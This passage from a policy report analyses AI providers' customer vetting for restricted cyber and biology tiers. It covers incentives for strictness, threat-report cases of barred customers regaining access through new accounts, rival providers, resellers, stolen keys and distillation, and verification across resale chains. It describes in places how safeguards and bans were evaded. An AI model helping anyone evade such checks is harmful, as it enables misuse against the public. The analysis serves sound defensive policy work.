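- A company that cooperates alone has little to lose.
- A company that exploits the others' cooperation has little to gain.

The last two conditions distinguish the games in the table. Compared with mutual strictness, a lone lenient provider gains 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and loses 1 in the assurance game. Sales, liability, reputation and government pressure affect these payoffs.

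The most direct evidence of how checks affect sales would be the companies' own records of how many honest customers abandon an application or cancel an account when a check begins. Restricting a model doesn't necessarily lose money. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), an economic model of AI markets, shows that a company can earn extra profit by reserving a stronger model for chosen partners, for as long as it withholds the model from everyone else. This could apply to the most exclusive cyber and biology programmes, but not to ID checks on ordinary customers, which add inconvenience without making the product scarcer.

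Liability and reputation probably give providers only a weak incentive to vet customers strictly at present. Askell and colleagues argue that customers can't easily judge how safe an AI system is and that much of the harm falls on other people. A business choosing a model can compare prices and test results, but it has little way of knowing how carefully the provider vets its other customers. Lax vetting would hurt the provider's reputation mainly after a publicised attack, and only if investigators could trace the attack to its model.

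Government pressure can hurt a provider far more than lost sign-ups, as it did when a government order forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026. But Fable 5 had strong safeguards, so such pressure gives providers a reason to avoid attention, which isn't quite the same as a reason to be stricter than their rivals.

The companies' safety policies also contain some evidence. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) states that some of its measures would effectively protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem in which developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace". Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It commits to following those recommendations only where it can be confident that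 other relevant developers are doing the same, which is the commitment a company in an assurance game would make.

OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its requirements in response to a rival. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and assess whether the adjustment meaningfully increased the overall risk of severe harm. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) treats OpenAI's attention to competitors as support for the theory that developers will race to the bottom without regulation. But lowering requirements after a rival has done so is consistent with either game, whereas lowering them while every rival stayed strict would be evidence of a prisoner's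 dilemma. The clause may change, since OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Anthropic's policy once had a similar clause, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, under which the company might lower its safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones, because its own models would then add little risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the old policy also presented some of today's industry-wide recommendations as unilateral commitments. For biological and chemical weapons, however, Anthropic still plans to maintain strong classifiers and access controls for trusted users whatever its competitors do.

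These documents cover catastrophic risks in general and contain little about customer checks. A company also has reason to present itself as willing to cooperate if others do, since admitting that it would undercut them would look worse. The companies' actions in 2026 are stronger evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set up tiered or restricted cyber programmes in their present form within about three months of one another. If leniency had won many valuable customers, at least one of the three companies might have held back. However, growing capabilities and shared government pressure could also explain the timing.

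The highest cyber and biology tiers seem better described as an assurance game, because they have few customers, exclusivity can be profitable and a serious attack would hurt the whole industry. Ordinary identity checks look more like a prisoner's dilemma. They inconvenience many honest people, and a provider that dropped them could gain customers without noticeably more attacks being traced to its model. Sharing information might be enough to keep standards strict in the highest tiers, but a common minimum for ordinary accounts would probably need penalties.

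### The case for strictness without an agreement

A provider can reasonably see no point in being strict when a rival checks almost nobody, but this argument is much weaker when the rival is merely lenient. Google reasons in a similar way when it decides whether a model is safe enough to release. If similarly capable models have few protections, it considers the risk added by its own model likely to be low. In the earlier example, if one of the strict providers dropped from 0.95 to 0.60 to match the lenient one, the applicant's chance of getting in somewhere would rise from 46% to 66%. If the remaining strict provider followed, it would rise to 78%, and each provider could use the others' leniency as an excuse. The relaxation would make no difference only if the same applicants fooled every provider.

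Strict checks also delay attackers. If the provider with the most capable model keeps dangerous customers out, those customers have to wait until a more lenient rival catches up. OpenAI was counting on such a head start for defenders when it began its cyber pilot. A four-month delay would let software companies repair many flaws. It would help less in biology, where developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer.

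Checks can deter people even if they are possible to pass. In Varian's model of an attacker and a defender, the attacker gives up if the attacker's ratio of cost to benefit is higher than the defender's. The defender then needs to do only enough to keep the attack unprofitable. Varian's model has a single defender, but an attacker choosing among AI providers can look for the one whose checks are easiest to pass. One provider's strictness still hinders attackers who need its AI model or don't know which of its rivals is lenient.

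It could be worth keeping applicants unsure which provider is lenient. Suppose that each refusal gives investigators a 10% chance of stopping the applicant before the next attempt. An applicant who tried the two strict providers first and the lenient one last would succeed about 39% of the time. One who started with the lenient provider would succeed about 45% of the time, almost as often as if nobody were investigating. Public rankings of providers' safeguards put pressure on the weak ones to improve, but attackers can also use them to decide where to start.

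Even a rejected application leaves evidence. The provider may hold a name, an identity document, a payment method and a stated purpose, which investigators could compare with the details of a later attack. Approved customers leave more evidence. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that the most capable systems be available only with identity checks, logging and the power to revoke access, so that every use can be traced to an accountable party. Such records help only if the provider keeps them, and they lead to the wrong person if the attacker used stolen credentials.

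Strictness can also reduce what investigators see. When a provider bans a suspicious customer, it can no longer see what they do, and their next provider may monitor less and keep fewer records. Restricting the customer's access and continuing to monitor them may sometimes be better than closing the account, provided the remaining access isn't dangerous.

Honest customers bear much of the burden of identity checks, which delay them too and sometimes wrongly refuse them. Whether that burden is justified depends on what the attacker can get elsewhere. A strict check at one company might delay the attacker by only an afternoon if several ordinary models would do, but it could delay them for months if no rival offers the capability.

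## Evidence that barred customers regain access

How long a strict check delays an attacker also depends on how easily barred customers regain access. Threat reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, together with American and British government warnings, describe four ways of doing this: opening new accounts with the same provider, using several providers at once, buying access from an unauthorised reseller, and using access stolen from another customer. Returns to the same provider are the best documented. There is much less evidence that barred customers move to other providers, although that is the main problem common standards would address.

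### New accounts with the same provider

The largest numbers come from distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic's regional rules already barred all three. New accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned, and one resale network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations.

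The bans didn't keep the three companies out. In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of distillation, including these three. It attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, up from 3.4 million in the February report, and more than 12 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, up from 150,000. Better detection may explain part of the increase, and Anthropic doesn't say how long a period the February figures cover.

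Alibaba lost even less time when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, because it quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of these accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a ban aimed at one company could affect others that used the same resale network.

Outsiders can't check these attributions against the account records. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the February cases to argue for export controls on chips.

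Much smaller operations also use many accounts. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news for rural viewers. OpenAI (2025) linked several accounts used to develop malware to a single Russian-language operator. But these operators may have held many accounts from the start rather than returning after a ban, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says how many of the accounts replaced banned ones.

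Stricter identity checks would hinder the large networks most. Under a rule like OpenAI's limit of one account per person, a pool of 5,000 accounts would need documents and faces from 5,000 people, while the Bangladeshi operator would need them from only 29. Anthropic already requires identity verification from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans those that fail, but it doesn't say how many pass. Criminals can also get around such checks by tricking other people into completing them. Anthropic found one group that did this to take over verified accounts on other online services.

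### Several providers at once

Many customers, honest and dishonest, pay for more than one AI model. For example, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as over 4,700 invented people and talked to at least 25,000 real people within two weeks. A model from another company suggested replies for the studio's human workers, and an image model made profile pictures. Anthropic's regional rules already excluded the studio, but Anthropic doesn't report that any provider had banned it beforehand.

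OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it was increasingly disrupting people who seemed to use several models. One repeat offender, an influence operation probably based in Russia, used ChatGPT to write prompts that appeared to be meant for other companies' video models. Zohaib Ahmed, chief executive of the deepfake-detection company Resemble.ai, told IT Brew (2025) that the report showed bad actors "hopping between models when they get banned". But OpenAI's description of the trend doesn't attribute it to bans, and a propagandist who wants a video needs a video model even if no chatbot provider has banned them.

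In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Their joint advisory lists the models each company targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the campaigns involved Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok and obtained billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) through millions of requests. The companies gained access through the providers' own APIs and through cloud platforms, aggregators and grey-market resellers. These totals show the scale of the activity, but not whether a ban at one provider increased traffic at another.

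China rejected the accusations the next day (Associated Press, 2026). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American campaign against distillation as a new round of technology controls. Anthropic and the US agencies both accept that distillation is a standard technique, and American companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about when it becomes illegitimate. But companies with no right to an account obtained thousands of accounts, which is a failure of customer verification regardless of how they used the models.

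Some of the best evidence of displacement concerns Zhipu, a Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai. It tried to extract the cyber capabilities of Fable, but Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results and it gave up. Anthropic then observed Zhipu employees switching to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, and says they switched because they judged the safeguards to be weaker. The investigators saw both the obstacle and the reason for the move, but the obstacle was a safeguard on requests rather than a ban, and one of the two models the employees switched to was also Anthropic's.

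Anthropic infers a similar move in the case of a researcher who used Claude to plan work on adapting bird flu to mammals. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic concludes that its safeguards force such researchers onto less capable models. This is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't mention the researcher trying a stronger model first, and the researcher may have chosen weaker models because they are cheaper.

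Another case began with a tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on its service. Anthropic investigated and found someone using Claude to write batches of 50 posts praising a Kenyan minister, which were meant to look like spontaneous public opinion. This person may have moved to Claude after OpenAI banned them, but Anthropic doesn't say when they started using Claude, so they may have used both services all along.

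### Unauthorised resale

An unauthorised reseller opens accounts in its own name, or in invented ones, and sells the use of them to people the provider wouldn't accept. Claude drafted the smallpox-related grant application in about an hour for someone who used such a reseller and so didn't need their own account. The reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers through a single account, and they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Anthropic traced the account to infrastructure shared with a network of accounts it had already banned, so the earlier ban had probably not stopped the reseller.

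Some people reach a model this way without knowing it. In ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. One of these customers, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. Anthropic could not check that customer because it saw only Moonshot's accounts.

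A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude, but gave its customers a different model and stole their credentials. Counting the customers of illicit resellers would therefore overstate how many people reach the model they want.

The British evidence comes from organisations under attack. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The NCSC can learn of attackers no provider has noticed, because victims report attacks whether or not an AI company has detected them.

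That sentence doesn't separate the two sources of AI. An attacker who buys from an illicit reseller is using a provider's model, and the provider could do something about it, whereas one who runs an open-weight model hasn't regained access to anything. The NCSC also said the hacking tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, so even shutting down every illicit reseller might only make attacks slower and more expensive.

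Identity checks would make it more expensive for resellers to replace banned accounts. They would be less effective against a reseller that keeps a few properly verified accounts and shares each among many customers. Providers can detect this sharing only from how the account behaves. Purchased transcripts are even harder to control, because the buyer doesn't need an account. The Chinese company SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude to train its models.

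### Stolen access

In the cases Anthropic describes, thieves stole keys and login sessions from its customers, not from Anthropic's own systems. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A Russian-speaking criminal took several providers' keys from a company that builds on their models, then tried similar attacks on roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. The criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt failed.

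Anthropic doesn't report that any of these thieves had lost an account of their own. Stolen keys also appeal to people who have never been banned, because the victim pays the bill and the activity appears under the victim's name. A stricter identity check on new customers wouldn't have helped, since the customers were genuine. The seven-day limit on keys in Anthropic's lowest cyber tier would have cut short the three-week campaign, unless the thieves could steal each replacement.

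Models restricted to vetted customers have a better record so far. Anthropic found no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, and no malicious cyber activity on Mythos models in the cases it studied between December 2025 and August 2026. Vetting may partly explain this. But there was also less misuse to find because far fewer people could use these models, and Anthropic had less time to detect misuse of Mythos 5, which appeared only in June.

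### What the cases establish

The table compares the main cases. "Barred" means that the provider's rules already excluded the customer, usually because of its location.

| Case | Who detected it | What they counted | Earlier ban or refusal | Would stricter identity checks have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's account pools | Anthropic | Nearly 5,000 accounts in the first pool | Barred; Anthropic then banned the first pool | Yes, by making thousands of accounts expensive |
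| Life-science platform | Anthropic | Dozens of researchers | Barred; Anthropic banned it, but it already used a competitor | Partly, since the operator returned under new identities |
| Zhipu's change of model | Anthropic | No separate figure for the switch | Barred; Fable's safeguards blocked the work | Partly, if both providers had applied them |
| Kenyan political posts | OpenAI, then Anthropic | Batches of 50 posts | Repeat offending at OpenAI; order of use unknown | Probably not, since a local marketer could pass honestly |
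| Dating apps | Anthropic | Over 4,700 personas and 25,000 users | Barred; no earlier ban reported | Partly, because the studio relied on resold access |
| Distillation advisory | US agencies | Millions of requests | Barred by Anthropic; bans at other providers unclear | Partly, but some traffic came through intermediaries |
| Attacks in Britain | NCSC | A rise, with no published share for resold access | Unknown | Only where attackers used a provider's model |
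| ShinyHunters' stolen key | Anthropic | About three weeks of use | None reported | No |

Alibaba and the life-science platform both returned to Anthropic after a ban. The platform also sent other companies' models the biology requests that Claude would refuse, and Zhipu turned to a rival's model when Fable's safeguards blocked its cyber work. Anthropic links both of these moves to its safeguards, not to a ban. A ban might have caused the move in the Kenyan case. The remaining cases show that people can get access they shouldn't have, which is a problem for each provider's own checks even if nobody moves between companies.

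### Why the cases don't give a rate

The reports contain few examples of displacement, but they don't show whether it is rare or common. A provider sees only the accounts it catches, and it can't see what a banned customer does on a competitor's service. If a criminal leaves Claude for a rival and the rival doesn't notice, neither company can report the move. The reports can also make displacement look more common than it is, because they leave out people who give up after a ban, while people who keep coming back give investigators more chances to notice them.

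Published cases are also a selected sample. Anthropic says its September report covers the most notable and novel cases it found, not typical misuse. It also says its larger set of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity includes only those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. OpenAI (2025) counted more than 40 networks it had disrupted and reported since February 2024, but a network can be one person or a large organisation. Dividing the number of known repeat offenders by any of these totals would therefore not produce a meaningful percentage.

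In a more systematic search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for harm. Most of the people Anthropic could identify as getting around a regional block may therefore be doing nothing dangerous.

### How to measure displacement

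A study that followed banned customers across several providers could settle much of this. Each provider would give an independent body a list of the accounts it had banned over, say, three months, with the reasons and enough identifying details to find the same customers elsewhere. The body would then check whether those customers had opened accounts at other providers or increased their use of existing ones. Providers would also need to establish whether the law allows them to pool such records.

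The study would need a comparison group, because customers often try a rival's product for reasons unrelated to a ban. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A better model from a competitor could attract customers just as quickly. The most useful comparison group would be accounts that a provider flagged for similar conduct but narrowly decided not to ban, matched by country, type of account and level of use.

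Suppose 200 of 1,000 banned customers open an account with another provider within 90 days, and 120 of 1,000 comparable customers who were not banned do the same. The ban would account for about 80 of the moves, a displacement rate of 8%. Without the comparison group, the estimate would be 20%.

The result would be sensitive to false identities. If the study found every new account in the comparison group but only half of those opened by banned customers, the true number of banned customers who moved would be 400, and the displacement rate would be 28%. Researchers could estimate how many accounts they were missing by testing the method on networks that investigators had already linked by other means, but the test would omit the most careful offenders.

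The study should also record what customers did after moving, because a banned user who only writes harmless code on a rival's model creates no danger by moving. The most important figure for safety is how many customers resumed the conduct that led to their ban and got useful help with it. Measuring this would require the second provider to examine their activity. If it keeps no prompts or answers, the study could establish only that the customers had moved there.

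Providers could use a simpler method to estimate how much they miss. Each time provider A bans a network, provider B searches its own past records for the same people. If B finds that 50 of A's banned networks had used its model, and it had caught 10 of them on its own, B's detection rate for such networks is about one in five. The real rate is probably lower, because a network careless enough for A to catch is also easier for B to catch. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes an existing agreement under which members of this industry body share information about potential threat actors. Members could therefore try this method on serious cases before anyone organises a full study, provided they count searches that find nothing as well as those that find a match.

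## Who verifies the customer when a model is resold

A provider can search its records for a banned customer only if that customer had an account with it. People who use its models through an authorised reseller often don't have one. The reseller, or a software company that bought from the reseller, may know who they are, but it is also possible that nobody does.

### The chain from provider to user

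A start-up that builds a chatbot on Claude can buy access to the model from Anthropic, from a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, or from an aggregator, a company that sells access to many providers' models through one account. The start-up's users may never learn which model answers them. Some aggregators send requests to models running on a cloud platform, which puts three companies between the provider and the user: the cloud platform, the aggregator and the start-up.

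A cloud customer may have contracts with both the cloud company and the model's provider. An earlier version of Anthropic's terms for Bedrock was an agreement between Anthropic and the customer, even though the customer reached Claude through Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, some models come with the seller's own licence agreement. Such contracts let a provider set rules for people it has never checked. For example, Anthropic (2024) allowed Google Cloud customers and their users to use Claude only in countries Anthropic supported.

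A provider can't identify a customer from their contract alone, because the cloud platform has the billing account, so the provider may have to ask the customer. Older commercial terms from Anthropic required customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and how they used the service.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Bedrock customers could use it only if they let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). With earlier Claude models, this data had stayed inside AWS. AWS has since taken over the review. It keeps Fable prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and Anthropic doesn't receive them, according to AWS's *Data retention*. If AWS's systems detect a possible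 violation, AWS may email the customer with questions and can suspend customers who don't reply, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

This arrangement reassures businesses that don't want another company to read their data, but it makes some misuse harder to recognise. The Moscow procurement manager's requests looked suspicious only when Anthropic read them together. If he had sent half through Bedrock and half through an Anthropic account, neither company would have seen the whole pattern.

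The table shows who holds what on four routes to a model.

| Route | Contract | Identity data | Prompts | Power to cut access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from the provider | Provider and customer | Provider | Provider, unless it has agreed to zero data retention | Provider |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS and customer, and in some cases also provider and customer | AWS | AWS, for models that require retention | AWS |
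| OpenRouter, an aggregator | OpenRouter and customer, who must also accept the provider's terms | OpenRouter | Pass through OpenRouter, which generally doesn't store them, to the company running the model | OpenRouter, also at the provider's request; provider |
| The start-up's chatbot | Start-up and user | Start-up, if it asks for any | Start-up and the company running the model | Start-up; companies further up the chain can block the start-up itself |

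### One approval on several cloud platforms

Anthropic can vet customers who buy its models from another company. For example, a bank that uses Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft can apply to the Cyber Verification Program by opening a free Anthropic account, signing in to Anthropic's verification portal and linking its cloud accounts. For each cloud account, the bank enters the identifier and completes a set-up step, such as running a command, to prove that the applicant is an administrator. Anthropic then reviews a single application, and the bank turns on its approved tier for each linked account. It can link another account later without applying again.

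The set-up step proves control of the cloud account but doesn't show who else uses it, so the bank still has to keep unapproved staff out. The approval also covers only the organisation that applied, so a subsidiary of the bank with its own Anthropic organisation has to apply separately.

People who use Claude inside another company's product can apply to Anthropic for Defense or Red Team Access through an enrolment link that the company gives them. Anthropic doesn't offer its highest tier this way.

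Anthropic's account linking on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms shows that one company's vetting decision can take effect on other companies' systems. This is the main technical requirement for mutual recognition. But the three companies are selling Anthropic's own model, so Anthropic can make its approval a condition of access, which it can't do for a rival provider's model.

Linking also establishes only who the customer is. Anthropic needs customers' data to see what they do, and the platforms differ on how that data is shared. On Google Cloud Agent Platform, Google's service for running AI models, customers must accept a safety addendum for each project and turn on data sharing with Anthropic for every model and location they use.

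Most Bedrock customers can't use the cyber programme yet, and only organisations with an exemption from data retention can join through Bedrock. Anthropic says this is because Bedrock doesn't support human review of automated safety flags, which the programme requires by default. This seems to conflict with AWS's statement that its staff may review flagged Claude conversations. The likely explanation is that AWS lists only Fable models as requiring human review, while the programme covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Amazon's customers can instead use Claude Platform on AWS, a separate product that supports every tier.

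Oddly, the exemption means that Anthropic admits Bedrock customers whose data nobody keeps, while turning away those who would accept retention but can't get the review. The rule favours customers who leave less evidence, although exempt organisations have presumably satisfied Anthropic in other ways.

Anthropic's planned solution is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a scheme for customer-controlled storage. When automated systems flag something, the alert goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A bank's security team is well placed to judge these alerts because it knows which of its testers had permission to attack which server. But if a testing firm's managers were using Claude for crime, the warnings would go to the firm itself. If Anthropic handles cyber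 alerts the same way, how it vets organisations at the start will matter more, because it will see less afterwards.

### Selling the results without the access

Many organisations have no testers of their own and hire a security company. The company may pass Anthropic's vetting, but Anthropic hasn't vetted its clients. Anthropic's basic approval therefore covers only internal work. For the separate approval that outside work needs, Anthropic distinguishes three cases:

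- In a managed service, the company's staff operate Claude, and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed.
- In a constrained product, customers use a defensive tool built on Claude but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts these only at the Defense tier and with data retention on.
- Any other product is unconstrained, such as one in which customers can write their own prompts. Anthropic doesn't accept applications for these yet.

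For the first two, the applicant must explain how the service or product works, and name a security contact and a company officer who signs off on it. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week.

OpenAI makes nearly the same division. Its Daybreak rules forbid customers to resell access, pass other people's requests through it or embed it in a product for outsiders, and OpenAI directs companies that want to serve customers of their own to its partner programme. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, partners can either build the models into products with bounded workflows and curated outputs or run a managed service in which their own trained staff operate the model. ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* reports that the partners' customers benefit from the model, but only the partners have direct access. Google DeepMind publishes no equivalent exception to its ban on sharing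 or selling Fairwind access.

Anthropic and OpenAI thus avoid vetting every client by limiting what clients can do. This works well against someone who wants the model to write a new attack, since they can't ask it to. It is less effective when the product's normal output is useful to an attacker. Suppose a constrained product scans code and reports which flaws are exploitable, so that customers can repair the worst ones first. A thief could upload source code stolen from a hospital's software supplier and receive a list of the best places to attack, without writing a prompt or seeing the model's raw output. To prevent this, the product company would have to check that its customers have a right to the code they submit. Neither provider's published summary includes this requirement, though Anthropic does ask who uses the product and how.

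OpenAI and Anthropic handle Bedrock differently. OpenAI offers Daybreak there through GPT-5.6 models, at both the Blue and Red tiers. For OpenAI's restricted models, AWS keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks and doesn't share it with OpenAI. AWS doesn't mention human review. OpenAI therefore appears to accept automated monitoring by AWS for its Red customers, while Anthropic generally requires human review even for its lowest tier. A security firm using both companies' models for the same work on Bedrock could have its flagged requests handled under two different rules. To recognise each other's approvals, providers would have to agree on which rule is enough, because approval depends partly on what the provider expects to notice later.

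### What aggregators ask and what they pass on

Aggregators make it easy to switch between models, which helps both start-ups comparing prices and people looking for a model that won't refuse their requests. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service*, updated in August 2026, require relatively little of new customers. An applicant may have to give an email address or other contact information, and declares that they are at least 18 and that OpenRouter hasn't previously suspended them. They buy credit in advance, from $5 to $25,000 at a time, and can pay in cryptocurrency. The terms don't describe a routine check of identity documents. A person who would have to give OpenAI a phone number to get an API key may therefore need only an email address at OpenRouter.

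OpenRouter's terms legally require customers to follow the rules of every provider whose model they use and to make sure their own users do too. Customers may not use a false identity, disguise their location to reach a model closed to their region, or resell API access, though they may build the models into their own products. OpenRouter can demand information to confirm that a customer is complying, and it can suspend access to a model if the provider asks it to. These powers help once somebody suspects a customer, but they don't prevent a dishonest applicant from accepting the terms and ignoring them.

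OpenRouter gives the provider very little information about customers. It tries to report the country a request came from but doesn't guarantee that the country is correct. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* explains that when a provider requires a user identity, OpenRouter sends a hash, a string of characters computed from the account's details that doesn't reveal them. The provider can tell that two requests came from the same source but can't tell whose they were.

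The hash makes it harder for customers suspended by mistake to appeal. OpenRouter tells these customers in its terms to resolve the matter with the provider, which may know them only by the hash. They would have to prove which hash was theirs, and would probably need OpenRouter's help to do it.

A business that buys from OpenRouter can also choose to label each of its own users, and OpenRouter includes the label in the hash. If a homework app with 5,000 pupils doesn't use labels, the provider sees them all as one customer, so a block triggered by one pupil's requests may cut off the other 4,999 too. With labels, the provider can block only that pupil. If the app's owner decides to cut off a pupil, it has to enforce that separately, because deactivating a registered user in OpenRouter's records doesn't stop that user's requests.

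Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a similar system at the company, which hosts websites and also runs an aggregator. Vercel forwards a business's label for each user to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, including when the model runs on certain cloud platforms. If one model is unavailable and Vercel sends the request to another provider's model, it includes the same label. Two providers could in principle use the label to recognise the same troublesome user, but only among that business's users, because the person would get a new label when they tried another business's product.

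Providers' standard contracts do little to strengthen these checks. Anthropic's commercial terms, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, forbid customers to resell its services without express approval, but don't specify which customer checks approval would require. Customer terms from Google also ban resale and require commercially reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised use. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement prohibited customers from reselling accounts or trading API keys but let them offer applications built on OpenAI's models. Customers were responsible for everything their users did and had to compensate OpenAI for certain third-party claims, but their listed obligations didn't include identifying those users.

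Holding a business responsible for its users is a reasonable substitute for identity checks if the business has money to lose. A large software company will watch its users because a lawsuit or a lost contract would hurt it. A two-person company with no assets has much less to fear, and an illicit reseller will abandon the account.

This creates a weakest-link problem within a single provider's business. If OpenAI tightened its checks on direct customers, people who wanted to avoid them could buy the same general models from the reseller with the weakest checks. Competing providers would have little reason to trust one another's checks on direct customers if their resellers' checks were much weaker.

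### Three ways to divide the responsibility

Responsibility for verifying customers could be assigned in three broad ways. The provider could verify everyone who uses its model, resellers could verify their own customers and submit to audits, or each company in the chain could have defined duties. All three are hard to apply to a chatbot that people can use anonymously.

Suppose the start-up's chatbot helps people practise Spanish. It is free, needs no sign-in and has 100,000 users a month. The start-up pays for the model through an aggregator. Most users practise ordering food, but the model can also discuss chemistry, and one user starts asking it about nerve agents.

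#### The provider verifies everyone

The provider could require every user to have an account with it. Part of the technology for this exists. OpenAI's *Service terms* describe Sign in with ChatGPT, which lets people use their ChatGPT account to sign in to another company's product. People who use it agree to share details such as their name and email address with that company.

A large advantage of this is that a ban would follow the user to every product built on that provider's models, so the person asking about nerve agents couldn't just switch to another of those products. But a sign-in isn't an identity check, because people can open a ChatGPT account without even giving a phone number. Proper checks at the estimated two dollars each would cost up to $200,000 for the first month's users, which a free language service could hardly afford. Many users would leave rather than show a passport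 to practise Spanish. The provider would also learn which outside products each person uses, and a start-up that switched between two providers' models might have to send its users through both companies' checks.

#### The reseller verifies under audit

Under the second arrangement, the company that deals directly with the customer verifies them. Governments have considered this for cloud computing. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed rules on how cloud companies identify their customers. A duty on the cloud company alone would cover the start-up, which is its customer, but not the person practising Spanish.

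Audits can work well where resellers keep a file on each customer. If an aggregator had skipped the check for 2% of its business customers, an auditor who examined 50 files at random would miss the problem about 36% of the time. With 200 files, the auditor would miss it less than 2% of the time. Such an audit would give a provider much better evidence about a reseller than a promise in a contract. It would also counter the reseller's incentive to be lenient, since resellers earn money only from customers they accept.

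The audit doesn't work for the chatbot start-up, which has no records of its users' identities to examine. The start-up could create them by asking users for ID, but then a tiny company would hold 100,000 people's identity documents, probably with weaker security than the provider's. Auditing every small product company would also be expensive. This arrangement works better for cloud platforms and aggregators, which have fewer and larger customers, than for the products built on them.

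#### Each company has defined duties

Under the third arrangement, the aggregator would identify the start-up. The provider wouldn't know who was using the model, so it would keep its full safeguards in place. The start-up would label each user and try to keep blocked users from returning, but nobody would have to identify the person practising Spanish.

OpenAI already runs a voluntary version of this for companies that build on its API. Its *Safety checks* recommend that these companies send an identifier for each user. OpenAI can currently block an identifier if it is highly confident that the user has broken its rules on risky biological or chemical activity, and it expects the company to stop that person from opening another account. When a company's traffic repeatedly looks dangerous, OpenAI warns the company and may end its access to the model if such requests continue, usually after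 seven days.

For people who aren't signed in, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests sending an identifier for the session, meaning a single visit. This is weak protection, because a user blocked for asking about nerve agents could probably get a new identifier by opening a private browser window. Blocks are harder on users of products that require sign-in. OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an identifier, so someone wrongly blocked in one of these products may lose access for good.

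The risk of losing its own access partly makes up for this, because it gives the start-up a reason to act. The start-up could ask users to sign in after ten messages, refuse topics unrelated to learning Spanish, or limit how many sessions can start from one network address. Refusing unrelated topics would probably help most, since few people learning Spanish need to discuss toxic chemicals. But a competitor could exploit this risk by flooding the chatbot with dangerous requests to get it shut down. The start-up would then have about a week to solve a problem it might not understand.

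Defined duties are the best of the three arrangements for ordinary models, mainly because the other two would either end anonymous use or leave it unregulated. They are acceptable only if the model's safeguards can block the nerve-agent questions without relying on the user's identity. If a provider has loosened those safeguards, it should vet each organisation itself, as Anthropic does for customers on cloud platforms. The start-up's chatbot should not have access to such a model.

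Providers could agree on many of these duties without sharing customers' names. They could require user identifiers instead of recommending them, set a deadline for resellers to act on suspension requests, and decide whether the provider or the cloud platform reviews flagged conversations. The identifiers would need little new engineering, since Vercel already accepts one label from a business and converts it to each provider's format.

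## Could providers share eligibility criteria?

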